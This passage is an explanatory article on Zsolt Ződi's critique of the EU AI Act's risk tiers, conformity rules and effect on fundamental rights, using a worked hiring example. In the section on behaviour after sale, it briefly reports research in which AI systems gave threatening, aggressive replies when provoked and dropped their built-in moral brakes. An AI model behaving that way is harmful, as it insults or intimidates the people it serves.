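# Zsolt Ződi's assessment of the EU AI Act's risk-based design

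## Zsolt Ződi and the structure of the AI Act

Zsolt Ződi (born 1967) is a Hungarian legal scholar and a research professor at the Institute of the Information Society of the Ludovika University of Public Service in Budapest. He writes about the regulation of internet platforms and artificial intelligence, legal theory, and the use of technology in legal work. According to his curriculum vitae, the Ludovika University of Public Service's *Zsolt Ződi*, he worked for legal publishing and information companies from 1996 to 2013, mostly at the Hungarian branch of Wolters Kluwer. He took a doctorate in legal informatics in 2012 and, according to the short biography in Portfolio's *dr. Zsolt Ződi*, earned his habilitation, a senior academic qualification, in 2021 with a book on the regulation of the information society. Much of his recent work concerns platforms such as Google, Meta and Amazon.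 *A Legal Theory of Platform Law* (Ződi, 2024) describes the platform as a general mechanism of coordination that tends to become unstable without intervention. He received the doctorate of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences for a thesis on platforms. The Academy's description, which the Ludovika University of Public Service's *Research professor at the Institute of the Information Society awarded doctorate* (2026) summarises, presents platform law as a new and separate field of law.

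In 2019, before the EU had a law on AI, Ződi argued that it should regulate AI with separate rules for each sector. He objects that the AI Act, which the EU later adopted, relies on rules made for product safety, which cannot protect fundamental rights (the rights in the EU Charter, such as non-discrimination and freedom of expression). He also criticises the Act's definition of AI.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. It is a horizontal law, meaning one set of rules covers AI across many fields, from surgery to hiring. Most of the duties fall on the provider, who develops an AI system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name. Fewer fall on the deployer, who uses the system in its own work.

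### The four risk tiers

How much a provider has to do depends on the risk its system poses. The European Commission's explanatory web page *AI Act* shows this as a four-level pyramid.

The top tier consists of the practices that Article 5 prohibits, such as building a facial recognition database by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or CCTV footage. The 2024 text published by the Council of the European Union contains eight such bans. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, added two more, on AI systems that generate intimate images of a real person without consent and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026. A provider who did not intend a system to produce such material still breaks the ban if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards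 are inadequate. The Commission counts the two additions as one, so its page lists nine prohibited practices.

The next category is high-risk systems, which providers may sell only after meeting the Act's strictest requirements for legal systems. One of the Commission's examples is software that sorts CVs for recruiters.

The third tier consists of systems with transparency duties under Article 50. The provider of a chatbot, for instance, must make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine. All other systems, such as spam filters, fall into the bottom tier, where almost nothing is mandatory. Their providers and deployers still have a general duty under Article 4 to promote knowledge of AI among their staff, but since the 2026 amendment they need not guarantee any particular level of it. General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate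 rules outside the tiers.

### Two routes into the high-risk tier

Article 6 decides which systems are high-risk, and it does so in two ways.

One way an AI system can be classed as high-risk is through Annex I, a list of EU product laws. The system must be a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. An AI component in a surgical robot is the standard example. The 2026 amendment narrowed this route somewhat. A component that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A product that needs outside assessment only for reasons such as radio interference no longer qualifies either.

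The other way a system can count as high-risk is through Annex III, which lists eight sensitive areas and the particular uses covered in each. In employment, the listed uses are recruiting or selecting people and making decisions that affect the terms of their work. In education, they include deciding who gets into a university.

This second route has an exception. Under Article 6(3), a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only improves work that a person has already finished. The exception does not apply to any system that profiles people. A provider who relies on it must write down the reasons before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database.

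The exit was a late addition. According to *Rebuilding the pyramid* (2025), by the Karlsruhe researcher Gil Gasiola, the Commission's 2021 proposal made every listed use high-risk without exception, and both the Parliament and the Council then pressed for a second test of the actual system and its context. In the final Act, legislators judged the risk of each use in the abstract, but a provider may argue that its particular system is harmless.

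The two lists also differ in how easily the EU can change them. The Commission can add uses to Annex III by itself if they fall within the eight areas and are at least as risky as the uses already there. The EU has to pass new legislation to extend the prohibitions in Article 5, as it did in 2026.

### What the provider of a high-risk system must do

Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements. In plain words, the provider must:

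- run a risk management process over the system's whole life and bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level (Article 9);
- train and test the system on data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and examine them for bias (Article 10);
- write technical documentation before the system goes on sale, and keep it up to date (Article 11);
- build the system so that it records events automatically in logs (Article 12);
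- give deployers instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances in which it may fail (Article 13);
- design the system so that people can oversee it, which includes disregarding its output and stopping it (Article 14);
- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness against errors and security against attack (Article 15).

The 2026 amendment did not change most of this wording. It moved Article 10's permission to use sensitive personal data for detecting bias to a new Article 4a, and it let somewhat larger companies use the simplified form of documentation. More importantly, the Commission can now limit particular requirements for systems on the Annex I route where the product law already gives equivalent protection.

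### A hiring system from design to market

Suppose a software firm wants to sell a system that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The firm is the provider, and the employers who buy the system are deployers. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, so the system is high-risk unless it qualifies for the exemption in Article 6(3). It almost certainly doesn't, because predicting from personal data how well someone will do a job is profiling under EU data protection law.

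Risk management begins while the firm is still designing the system. The firm has to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, for example that a system trained on past hiring decisions will rank women lower. It also has to consider foreseeable misuse, such as an employer rejecting everyone below a certain rank without reading a single application. The firm should then remove what risk it can through design, control what it cannot remove, and give employers information and, where appropriate, training. Article 9 limits these duties to risks that the firm can reasonably reduce by these means.

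Before selling the system, the firm tests it against measures and thresholds it has set in advance. For instance, it might set a maximum gap between the rates at which the system recommends men and women. The Act does not specify this maximum, and Article 9 does not define when the remaining risk is acceptable. To test for ethnic bias, the firm may need data on ethnic origin, which data protection law normally restricts. Article 4a permits the use of such data only where synthetic or anonymised data would not be sufficient, and the firm must delete the data on ethnic origin once it has corrected the bias.

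The firm must then write technical documentation that lets an authority judge whether the system meets the requirements. Article 17 also requires a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data handling and responsibility within the company. Harmonised technical standards, which the European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request, are meant to make these duties manageable. A firm that follows them is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. A firm may choose not to follow them, but it must then document how it complies instead. The standards for the AI Act are late, and the European Parliament and Council gave the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

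The next step is the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the requirements. For a hiring system, the firm carries out this check itself, because biometric systems are the only Annex III uses that currently call for an outside assessment body. On the Annex I route, the provider follows the procedure in the relevant product law, which then also covers the AI Act's requirements. Such procedures often involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for the work. Some product laws let manufacturers assess themselves if they follow harmonised standards. Manufacturers keep that option for a product with high-risk AI in it only if they also apply standards or official common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

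Once the system passes the firm's own check, the firm signs an EU declaration of conformity, registers the system in the EU database and affixes the CE marking, which also appears on toys and medical devices. If the marking cannot go on the system itself, it goes on the packaging or accompanying documents. The system can then be sold throughout the EU.

The firm's duties continue after the sale. It must collect data on how the system performs in use and use them in its risk management. It must report serious incidents, which include deaths, injuries and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. If the firm has reason to think that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system at once. It must also keep the documentation for ten years. The market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, can demand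 to see the documentation and any logs the firm controls.

The firm does not have to meet these requirements yet. The amendment moved the starting date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the requirements apply to systems on the Annex I route from 2 August 2028. A hiring system already on the market by its starting date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

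### The product-safety model

Very little in this sequence is specific to AI. Medical device manufacturers also manage risks, compile a technical file, go through a conformity assessment, sign a declaration and affix the CE marking. The pattern comes from EU product-safety law, specifically a package of measures known as the New Legislative Framework. Its core dates from 2008, and a regulation on market surveillance was added in 2019. Legislators set general requirements, and standards bodies work out the technical detail. The manufacturer then takes responsibility for the product, while authorities concentrate on products already on sale.

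The AI Act fits this model closely. A company whose product contains high-risk AI can keep a single technical file for both sets of rules and add the AI checks to its existing risk and quality procedures. Those procedures must now also protect fundamental rights. Gil Gasiola points out that the New Legislative Framework deals with the risks of unsafe products, whereas laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation dealt with risks to fundamental rights. The AI Act handles both kinds of risk through one procedure, a choice that Ződi disputes.

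### Where the pyramid misleads

In 2019 the German Data Ethics Commission, an advisory body, proposed a five-level pyramid for algorithmic systems, which the European Commission mentions in its impact assessment. The European Commission's later four-level version has become the usual way to explain the AI Act, and it suggests that readers can find a system's level and read off the duties that go with it. Gil Gasiola argues that this doesn't work.

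The first problem with the pyramid is its transparency tier. Article 50 imposes duties in particular situations, whatever the system's risk is otherwise. If the hiring firm adds a chatbot that interviews applicants, it must still meet all the requirements of Articles 9 to 15, and it must also make sure that applicants know they are talking to a machine. That one product therefore sits in two tiers of the pyramid. Gil Gasiola would instead say that each system has exactly one risk level and that the transparency duties apply alongside the levels without forming one, but the firm's duties are the same under either description.

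The pyramid also omits systems exempted from high-risk status under Article 6(3). Their providers must still document and register them, so they do not belong among the systems with no specific duties. Gil Gasiola gives them a separate level, "non-high risk". The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept both duties, so these systems still do not fit the pyramid.

Gil Gasiola is less convincing on the exceptions to the prohibitions. Employers, for example, may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Gasiola worries that a system exempted from the ban might fit neither route to high-risk status in Article 6 and so fall into the lowest risk tier, although the danger that justified the ban remains. He would therefore treat it as high-risk automatically. The Act has no such rule, but one is hardly necessary in his own example, because emotion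 recognition is among the biometric uses in Annex III and is high-risk on that ground.

Gil Gasiola proposes replacing the pyramid with a chain of yes-or-no questions. Is the practice on the Article 5 list, and does an exception apply? Does the system meet both conditions for regulated products? If not, is its use in Annex III, and is the risk significant? The order matters because a provider can plead the absence of significant risk only on the Annex III route. The chain also reveals what he calls a significant loophole. A system on neither list stays in the lowest risk category even if it proves dangerous in a particular use, because the classification has no step for moving it up. The Commission can close part of this gap by adding new uses to Annex III within its eight areas, but the EU would have to amend the Act to cover uses outside them.

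## 2018 to 2023: separate rules for each sector, or one law for all AI

The AI Act lists sensitive uses by field, but hiring software and border-control software must meet the same requirements. Ződi had predicted a different arrangement before the Commission proposed this one.

Ződi had already covered robots and AI in a Hungarian book, which the Institute for Legal Studies' *Platforms, robots and the Law, New Regulatory Challenges in the Information Society* (2018) summarises in English. Its main idea is that regulation has problems because the narratives and metaphors behind old legal concepts, such as "intermediary" and "media", are in crisis. The forecast about sectors came a year later.

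### The talk of June 2019

Ződi gave a talk on robots and AI on 5 June 2019. In his slides, *Robotjog?* ("Robot law?") (Ződi, 2019), he argues that robotics needs regulation, but of a different kind from both what the novelist Isaac Asimov imagined and what exists now. He also argues that rules for people and code for machines differ in nature, which will cause all sorts of trouble. He predicts sectoral rules that concentrate on the risks of each field, rather than a single robot law.

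Asimov's fictional robots may not harm people or let them come to harm. They must obey people unless that would cause harm, and protect themselves unless this conflicts with the other two laws. Ződi considers these laws too general to be useful in practice, and says they are already untrue. He gives no example, but an armed military robot would be an obvious one.

By existing regulation he means the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must still let the person ask for human intervention, express a view and contest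 the decision. It must also provide information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.

Ződi asks the audience to apply this to a client who has entrusted money to a robo-adviser, a program that gives investment advice or invests on the client's behalf. He asks how much the program would have to report about its decisions and the parameters behind them, and what it would mean for the client to request human intervention at any time or to express a point of view. He calls the result obviously absurd and compares it to the story that early car owners needed someone to walk ahead of them with a flag.

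This is a little unfair to Article 22, which does not contain the words "at any time". A client who has lost money could reasonably ask a person at the firm to review what the program did. The example is a better argument against having a person check every trade, because a client who wanted that would hardly need an automated service. It also doesn't apply to every other use, since a rejected job applicant can sensibly ask for a person to read the CV. The robo-adviser example therefore supports Ződi's third thesis, that one rule suits some fields badly, better than it supports the claim that the rights in Article 22 are absurd in general.

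### Law and code

Engineers are teaching autonomous vehicles to recognise and obey traffic signs. Ződi thinks this is necessary only while people and robots share the roads, because robots apply code and don't need human rules. Legal language is also hard to convert into code. He quotes the American lawyer Lee Loevinger, who complained in 1949 that legal terms are almost all "vague verbalizations".

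People can keep three or four variables in mind when they make a decision, but machines can handle any number, so Ződi asks why rules for machines should stop at three or four. Speed limits are one example, though not his. A road sign shows one number because that is what drivers need, but code could set a separate limit for each car based on its tyres, its load, the rain and the traffic. If the car hits someone, a court has to work out which rule applied, and the injured person probably can't read it. Ződi foresees a dual legal system of this kind, and asks on what basis people would litigate under it and whether law in human language would survive.

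Such a limit could also change from minute to minute. People want to know the rules in advance, but according to Ződi predictability has no value for machines, which could even learn from one another and change the rules themselves. That may be true of the car, but a pedestrian still benefits from being able to predict what it will do.

Turning a rule into code also forces people to state the values behind it, and some values are hard to state. Justice, for example, requires judges to decide each case on its own particulars but also to decide like cases alike. Ződi wonders whether there will be any like cases in future, presumably because a machine that compares hundreds of variables will always find some difference.

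Programmers currently turn legal rules into code, but Ződi expects this to change, perhaps with a new profession of "legal knowledge engineers". He leaves open who would translate the code back into language that people understand, or whether society would give up on this. He also doubts the legitimacy of rules written as code. The political community already has almost no control over many technical legal rules, and code may also be unintelligible and unpredictable. Large multinationals own most of the code that organises people's lives.

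Ződi's profile at the Ludovika University of Public Service lists a forthcoming article on the same theme, asking whether code will supersede law. But arguments that code differs from law do little to support sectoral regulation, since the difference is as great in healthcare as in transport.

### Ződi's case for sectors

Ződi's argument for sector-specific rules begins with the claim that the rules on robots don't belong in data protection law. He has since explained that data protection law governs how organisations may obtain, store and use personal data, while a right to an explanation concerns the substance of a decision about someone. He also favours separate rules because every field has different risks. He accepts that some problems are common to all fields, and refers to ethics codes for the usual answers.

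For autonomous vehicles, Ződi lists rules on documenting accidents, compensation, compulsory insurance and data security. Vehicles would also need rules on cooperating and sharing what they have learned, and standards for communicating with each other. He leaves open whether anyone would be criminally liable. In medicine, he lists wrong diagnoses, a duty to share knowledge, the criteria a system should use to allocate scarce resources if people entrust it with that task, and any critical decision on which someone's life or health depends.

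Systems that assist with law-making are a partial exception, because Ződi thinks general principles may work best there, but he would add a rule against bias towards minorities. He also writes that human review must always be possible, then questions whether this should hold in every case.

These examples are good evidence that cars and hospitals raise different questions, but they don't rule out a general law that sets some common duties and leaves compensation and insurance to other legislation.

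### The writings of 2021

In January 2021 the blog of Ződi's institute published the fourth part of his series on the dilemmas of regulating AI. *Fehér könyv és stratégia* (Mazsu 2022), which compares the Commission's 2020 white paper on AI with Hungary's AI strategy, cites it for the view that a "one-fits-all" solution is unlikely. The citation is weak evidence of what Ződi then thought about sectors. The view sounds like the third thesis of 2019, but Mazsu is discussing how different countries solve similar problems.

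In the same year, Ződi and Bernát Török, the head of the institute, published *A mesterséges intelligencia szabályozási kihívásai* ("The regulatory challenges of artificial intelligence"), a volume of 22 studies by Hungarian authors (Török and Ződi, 2021). In the preface, the university's rector, András Koltay, attributes a comparison between AI and Anglo-American case law to a blog post by Ződi. The comparison is that an AI system cannot readily give reasons as a court does, but it might justify a decision by pointing to similar earlier ones.

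Ződi's own chapter is about platforms. According to the editors' introduction, it adds algorithmic coordination to the market, bureaucratic and ethical coordination in the economist János Kornai's theory. On a marketplace platform, for example, a visible hand replaces the market's invisible one. Ződi attributes the law's uncertainty about platforms to this mechanism's peculiarities. The chapter continues the 2019 theme of code as a means of control, but has no direct bearing on whether AI law should follow sectors.

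According to Török and Ződi's summary, some of the other contributors disagreed with Ződi's 2019 view. Attila Péterfalvi, the president of Hungary's data protection authority, concluded that existing data protection rules could deal with the risks of AI. Gergely G. Karácsony wanted AI to be regulated like medicines, with an authority testing and approving each development. Török was closer to the sectoral view. He argued that regulation should depend on whether algorithms promote or damage the values of a particular area, and that this cannot be decided for algorithms in general.

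### The proposal of April 2021

Ződi has no known comments from these years on the Commission's proposal, so the following comparison with his forecast is not his own.

The forecast seems wrong at first, because the Commission proposed one law, with one definition of AI and one set of requirements for all high-risk systems. The journalist Jedidiah Bracy described it as the first horizontal regulation of AI in the world. But he also reports an estimate by Dragoș Tudorache, one of the members of the European Parliament who led work on the bill, that it would leave 80 to 90 per cent of AI activities unregulated.

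The high-risk list in Annex III, however, was organised by field, covering biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. In *How to evaluate the risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues say the proposal's risk categories depend statically on broad fields of application. A system's field thus helped determine whether the requirements applied to it, but had much less influence on their content, which Ződi had also expected to vary by field.

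The proposal treated his examples in different ways. It largely left cars, aircraft and ships to their own safety laws, as the final Act does. The Commission has to take the general AI requirements into account when it adopts new rules under those laws, but the rules remain sectoral, which is close to what Ződi predicted. Medical devices came under both their own regulation and the new one. Among private financial services, the high-risk list covered credit scoring but not robo-advisers. Article 22 of the GDPR, which Ződi had found absurd when applied to robo-advisers, stayed in force.

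The proposal also imposed binding duties to address many of the common problems he had associated with ethics codes. In its response, the University of Aberdeen welcomed the horizontal approach and the use of existing product-safety law, but wanted some issues clarified. A general law can also cover products that have no safety law of their own, an advantage that Ződi's talk did not address. The EU could have added AI rules to existing safety laws for cars and medical devices, but no comparable law provided for checks on hiring software before sale.

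Article 22 of the GDPR gives rights to the person affected by a decision, whereas the proposal mostly put duties on the provider. *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* argues that this move away from the GDPR's rights-based approach weakens the protection of human rights. In the robo-adviser example, however, the change looks like progress, since a provider can test a program more easily than a client can challenge its advice.

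### Ebers's critique of the risk-based approach

In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024), of the University of Tartu in Estonia, considers risk-based regulation the right approach to AI but argues that important provisions of the Act do not follow it. He examines the adopted text, though many of the features he criticises date from the proposal.

His complaint about duplication is closest to Ződi's position. The Act applies alongside older laws that often regulate the same matter differently. For example, the GDPR requires human intervention in certain automated decisions and the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but the conditions and legal consequences differ. Machinery law requires manufacturers to enable the recording of data on safety-related decisions, while the Act requires automatic event logs throughout a system's life. Companies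 may also have to deal with several authorities and, in the worst case, pay two fines for the same facts.

Medicine provides a good argument for sectoral rules. Some opaque systems, such as deep neural networks, are much more accurate than systems whose reasoning people can follow. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer can try to show that the benefits of a device that uses an opaque system outweigh the risks of its opacity. Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act permits the same trade-off, because the Act focuses on preventing risks and has no independent test of benefits.

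Separate laws for each sector would not by themselves resolve some of his other objections. Because Annex III classifies uses in the abstract, it can cover a harmless tool that finds duplicates in a dataset, unless the provider shows that the tool is exempt. An AI system used in healthcare may escape the strict rules if it does not legally count as a medical device, even if it endangers patients. A law on medical AI would still have to distinguish a system that diagnoses cancer from one that books appointments.

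Ebers also sees little evidence behind the choice of categories. The Commission acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and it relied heavily on public consultations that used closed questions and suggested answers. Ebers concludes that the categories are a political compromise and largely arbitrary. Ződi offered no data for his choice of sectors either, although he was giving a talk, which needs less supporting evidence than a bill.

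Ebers has further objections that apply whether there is one law or many. He thinks the definition of AI covers almost all software, so predictable programs face the same duties as machine learning. He also doubts that a scale of risk suits fundamental rights, since an activity either violates a right or does not.

Ződi expected separate rules for each sector, but Ebers would keep the Act and correct it through Commission guidelines, changes to Annex III and harmonised standards. The Act's wording often leaves room for this. Human oversight, for instance, must be commensurate with a system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so the same article could require different measures in a hospital and a school. This is a good answer to much of the 2019 case for sector rules, because the rules could vary by field even under a single law. But technical standards would then contain much of the detail,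 and Ződi had warned in 2019 that the political community has almost no control over technical rules.

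## The adopted Act: why Ződi says product rules cannot protect fundamental rights

Ződi's main criticism of the AI Act is that engineers' methods for checking products do not work for fundamental rights. This goes further than his worry about technical rules, since it would apply even if an elected parliament wrote every standard.

Ződi made the argument in the opening chapter of *Felelős AI* ("Responsible AI"), a collection on how to govern AI. Judging by its title, the chapter is about the conflict between engineering and legal thinking in AI legislation. Hungary's media authority (NMHH) supported the book, and its list of supported works, *A Nemzeti Média- és Hírközlési Hatóság által támogatott tudományos művek és kiadványok*, dates it to 2024. The EU adopted the Act in June of that year, so Ződi may have written about a late draft.

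Hungarian Conservative's *Hungarian Researchers Critique EU’s AI Legislation and Warn About Societal Impacts* summarises the authority's announcement of the book, not Ződi's chapter itself. According to the article, he argues that legislators originally designed product conformity for physical goods and that it relies on quantities engineers can measure. He says this method cannot deal with discrimination, freedom of expression, the rule of law or democracy, which nobody can quantify. He concludes that the Act's conformity rules are unsuitable for preventing human rights violations.

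### What a product test can measure

In his slides *Az európai Mesterséges Intelligencia Rendelet generatív MI-re vonatkozó szabályai* ("The European AI Regulation's rules on generative AI"), hosted by the Hungarian telecommunications and IT association HTE, Ződi calls the Act a product-conformity law and AI the 27th product group under the New Legislative Framework. He adds that, on the Act's logic, the danger comes from using AI in particular situations, such as employment or banking decisions, rather than from the technology itself. He does not say so in the slides, but this makes product rules an odd choice, since many of the checks take place before anyone has used the product.

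The point about physical goods is the weakest part of the argument. EU medical device law belongs to the same framework and has covered software for years, including programs that help doctors read scans.

Measurement is a more serious problem. To check a toy for lead, a laboratory measures how much comes out of the paint and compares the result with a legal limit. Setting that limit takes a value judgement about how much risk to children is acceptable, but everyone agrees that less lead is better. With discrimination, people can disagree about which of two results is better.

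### Two ways to select 80 people

In an invented example, which does not come from Ződi, a hiring system has to sort 200 applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. In group A, 50 applicants are qualified, and in group B, 30 are. A faultless system selects those 50 and those 30. An employer who dislikes the gap could instead select 40 from each group.

| | Faultless selection | Equal numbers |
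|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 50 | 40 |
| Selected from group B | 30 | 40 |
| Qualified people rejected | 0 | at least 10 |
| Unqualified people accepted | 0 | at least 10 |

The employer cannot avoid the mistakes in the right-hand column. Group A has 50 qualified people for 40 places, so at least ten of them miss out. Group B has only 30 qualified people for 40 places, so at least ten unqualified people get in. Any other number of places, if it is the same for both groups, also leads to at least 20 wrong decisions. For example, taking 30 people from each group means rejecting 20 qualified people from group A, and taking 50 from each means accepting 20 unqualified people from group B.

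A firm can calculate all of this exactly, so discrimination can in some sense be measured. But the firm cannot determine from the figures which result is lawful.

Under EU equality law, a neutral-looking practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The faultless system selects 50 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B, which a court could well regard as such a disadvantage. The employer would reply that it chose exactly the qualified people, and the court would ask whether the job needs the qualification. Five years of unbroken experience might be necessary for one post and an arbitrary requirement for another, so the same software with the same test results could be lawful at one employer and unlawful at another.

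Selecting 40 from each group is also legally risky. If the employer reached equal numbers by treating the groups differently, the qualified people it rejected from group A could complain of direct discrimination. EU law allows only limited positive action in favour of disadvantaged groups. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the EU Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that let a candidate of the under-represented sex get a university post ahead of a better-qualified one.

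A harmonised standard can't settle this in advance, because its drafters don't know the job. They could set a maximum gap, as American agencies did in 1978 with a rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. The faultless system would fail that test, since 30 per cent is only three-fifths of 50. But even under the American guidelines, a failure was only evidence of discrimination, and the employer could still justify the result. Following a European standard would not settle the matter either, because the legal presumption it brings does not extend to equality law.

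Tests can still reveal a good deal. Suppose the system selects 30 people from group B, of whom only 24 are qualified. It has then rejected six of the group's 30 qualified applicants, or 20 per cent, and none of group A's. The employer can't justify that gap by pointing to qualifications. The firm could also change only the name on a CV to see whether the ranking changes, and repeat both tests after every update. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) suggests that the Act may push research on AI fairness towards reproducible ways of measuring risk, which would make such results easier to compare.

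All these figures depend on who counts as qualified. If the firm judges this by past hiring decisions, it may be measuring old prejudice. Perhaps 45 people in group B could do the job, but earlier managers would have recognised only 30 of them. The system would then reject 15 capable people, and the test would show no errors.

Ződi found a similar difficulty with the requirement of explainability in *Algoritmikus megmagyarázhatóság és jogi érvelés* ("Algorithmic explainability and legal reasoning") (Ződi, 2022). He set out to show that the term had become entangled with accountability, lawfulness and transparency, and now had contradictory meanings. An engineer who wants to test for explainability has to choose one of these meanings first, which is a legal decision.

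### Speech, democracy and behaviour after the sale

Measurement is relatively easy in hiring, because employers make the same kind of decision about many comparable people. It is harder with freedom of expression. A firm could count how often its system marks applicants down for political posts on social media, but whether an employer may do this depends on the job and the post. Much of the software that affects speech, such as online platforms' moderation tools, is not on the high-risk list, so the conformity rules don't apply to it.

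Recital 1 of the Council of the European Union's text of the Act lists democracy and the rule of law among the things the Act should protect. Annex III includes systems meant to influence how people vote. Ződi's objection is strongest for these systems, because a provider could test how accurately its system predicts voters' reactions, but no test would show how much damage to democracy is acceptable.

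Testing before sale also works less well when a system's behaviour depends on the user. In the Klubrádió interview *Ződi Zsolt*, Ződi discussed research in which AI gave threatening and aggressive replies when provoked. He said that AI can "forget" its built-in moral brakes because it tries to adapt to the conversation. A chatbot that interviews job applicants could therefore pass every test and still insult someone later. The provider's duty to collect data after the sale partly addresses this, since the data may reveal the problem, but only after someone has been insulted.

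### Safeguards beyond the product test

The Act supplements its product tests with rules that address fundamental rights directly. A threat to these rights can be a reason to add a use to Annex III or to deny a system the exemption in Article 6(3). Under Article 82, if a system meets all the requirements but still endangers fundamental rights, the market surveillance authority must make the company remove the risk.

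Article 27 of the 2024 text comes closest to the legal assessment that a product test can't provide. It requires certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect and what harm those groups may suffer. They must also explain how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how to complain. They must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

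Ződi told an event on 18 September 2025 that the assessment would become a "ticking exercise" for auditors, according to the Institute for Legal Studies' *The evolving role of legal scholarship during the implementation of the EU* (2025). He said that the legislators had noble intentions, but that effects on human rights are hard to quantify and fit badly with product compliance.

That explanation is not entirely convincing, because Article 27 requires a description in words and sets no numerical threshold. The procedure better supports his prediction. The Commission's AI Office is supposed to supply a questionnaire, and deployers can go ahead without anyone's approval. Data protection law is stricter, because an organisation must consult the data protection authority before processing data if its impact assessment finds a high risk that it cannot reduce.

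Article 27 also covers only some deployers: public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. A ministry that buys the hiring system must carry out the assessment, but an ordinary private employer need not. Ződi also expects nearly all AI systems in the public sector to count as high-risk. If he is right, officials will have many of these questionnaires to fill in, which is unlikely to encourage careful thought about each one. Nobody can check his prediction until these duties start to apply in December 2027.

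Human oversight helps with individual cases. A recruiter who reads the CVs may notice that the system has rejected a good candidate and overrule it. But discrimination is often visible only in the totals. A recruiter who reviews the faultless system's decisions one file at a time will find nothing wrong and will not see the gap between 50 and 30. People also tend to rely too much on a machine's output, a problem that Article 14 mentions.

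Moraes (2026), in *From Ethics to effective Legal Protection*, is more optimistic about what designers can do. Moraes distinguishes ethics by design, which nobody can enforce, from legal protection by design, which builds legally binding safeguards into the technology. For instance, a hiring system could block automatic rejections and let every applicant contest the ranking. This would make a discriminatory decision easier to challenge, but the designer would still have to choose whether to select 50 and 30 or 40 and 40.

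Rejected applicants can also rely on older laws, including the GDPR. The Hungarian lawyer Balázs Kóródi describes the GDPR as a fundamental-rights law in *Fejlesztők kötelezettségei és felelőssége az AI Act és a GDPR alapján* ("Developers' duties and liability under the AI Act and the GDPR"). The Act leaves the GDPR and equality law in force, and a CE marking is no defence against a discrimination claim. Once an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. Equality authorities can obtain documentation about the system, and the applicant can ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision.

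These laws make Ződi's conclusion less alarming in practice, because the conformity rules alone don't have to prevent every violation. But applicants can complain of discrimination only if they suspect it, and a rejection letter is unlikely to include how the system treated the other 199 people.

### The same tension by another route

Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, find a similar problem without starting from measurement. They argue that product safety and fundamental rights protection are traditions of EU law with different structures, and that combining them can fail if the Act does not allow for the differences.

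They draw on three themes from research on law and technology. The "pacing problem" is that technology changes faster than law. The "regulatory lens" is about how regulators' view of a technology shapes the rules they make for it. "Institutional path dependence" is institutions' tendency to keep working as they did before. An authority with long experience of toys and machines, for example, might look for technical faults in a hiring system and miss the discrimination.

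Another version of Almada and Petit's *The EU AI Act* compares the Act to a medley that tries to combine the best of both traditions but may deliver too little of either. Almada and Petit are therefore worried about safety as well as rights, whereas the summary of Ződi's chapter mentions only rights. They also propose adjustments to the Act, so they presumably think the combination could work better. If Ződi is right that some values are inherently unquantifiable, better standards won't solve that part of the problem.

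### Useless or only insufficient

As Ződi argues, a conformity assessment cannot prove that a system respects fundamental rights. The conformity rules are therefore insufficient, but they are still useful. The test that found six wrongly rejected people in group B would let the firm correct the system before it wrongly rejected any real applicants. Ződi himself sees a limited benefit in a different part of the Act, the rules on generative AI. He writes in his slides that those rules won't protect people from AI's risks but may at least make it possible to find out what went wrong. That information would help an applicant with a discrimination claim.

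Other writers share his doubts about how much the Act can do. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls standards and conformity the Act's "real engine room" and says the Act is closer to CE marking than to a constitutional charter. *The European Union’s AI Act* says there are good reasons to doubt that the Act's architecture will protect people effectively.

An insufficient check can also do harm if people trust it too much. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that the Act is also meant to protect fundamental rights. Employers may therefore take the CE marking as a sign that a hiring system does not discriminate, and stop checking for themselves. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system, but on the basis of the provider's instructions. If those instructions don't mention selection rates, an employer may never calculate them.

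## 2025 and 2026: the definition of AI, general-purpose models and the amended Act

The Act's requirements apply only to software that meets the legal definition of AI. In a 2025 article for the Hungarian journal *Gazdaság és Jog* ("Economy and Law"), Ződi wrote about what that definition covers. Herman (2026) summarises the article in *Az EU AI Act hazai implementációja* ("The implementation of the EU AI Act in Hungary").

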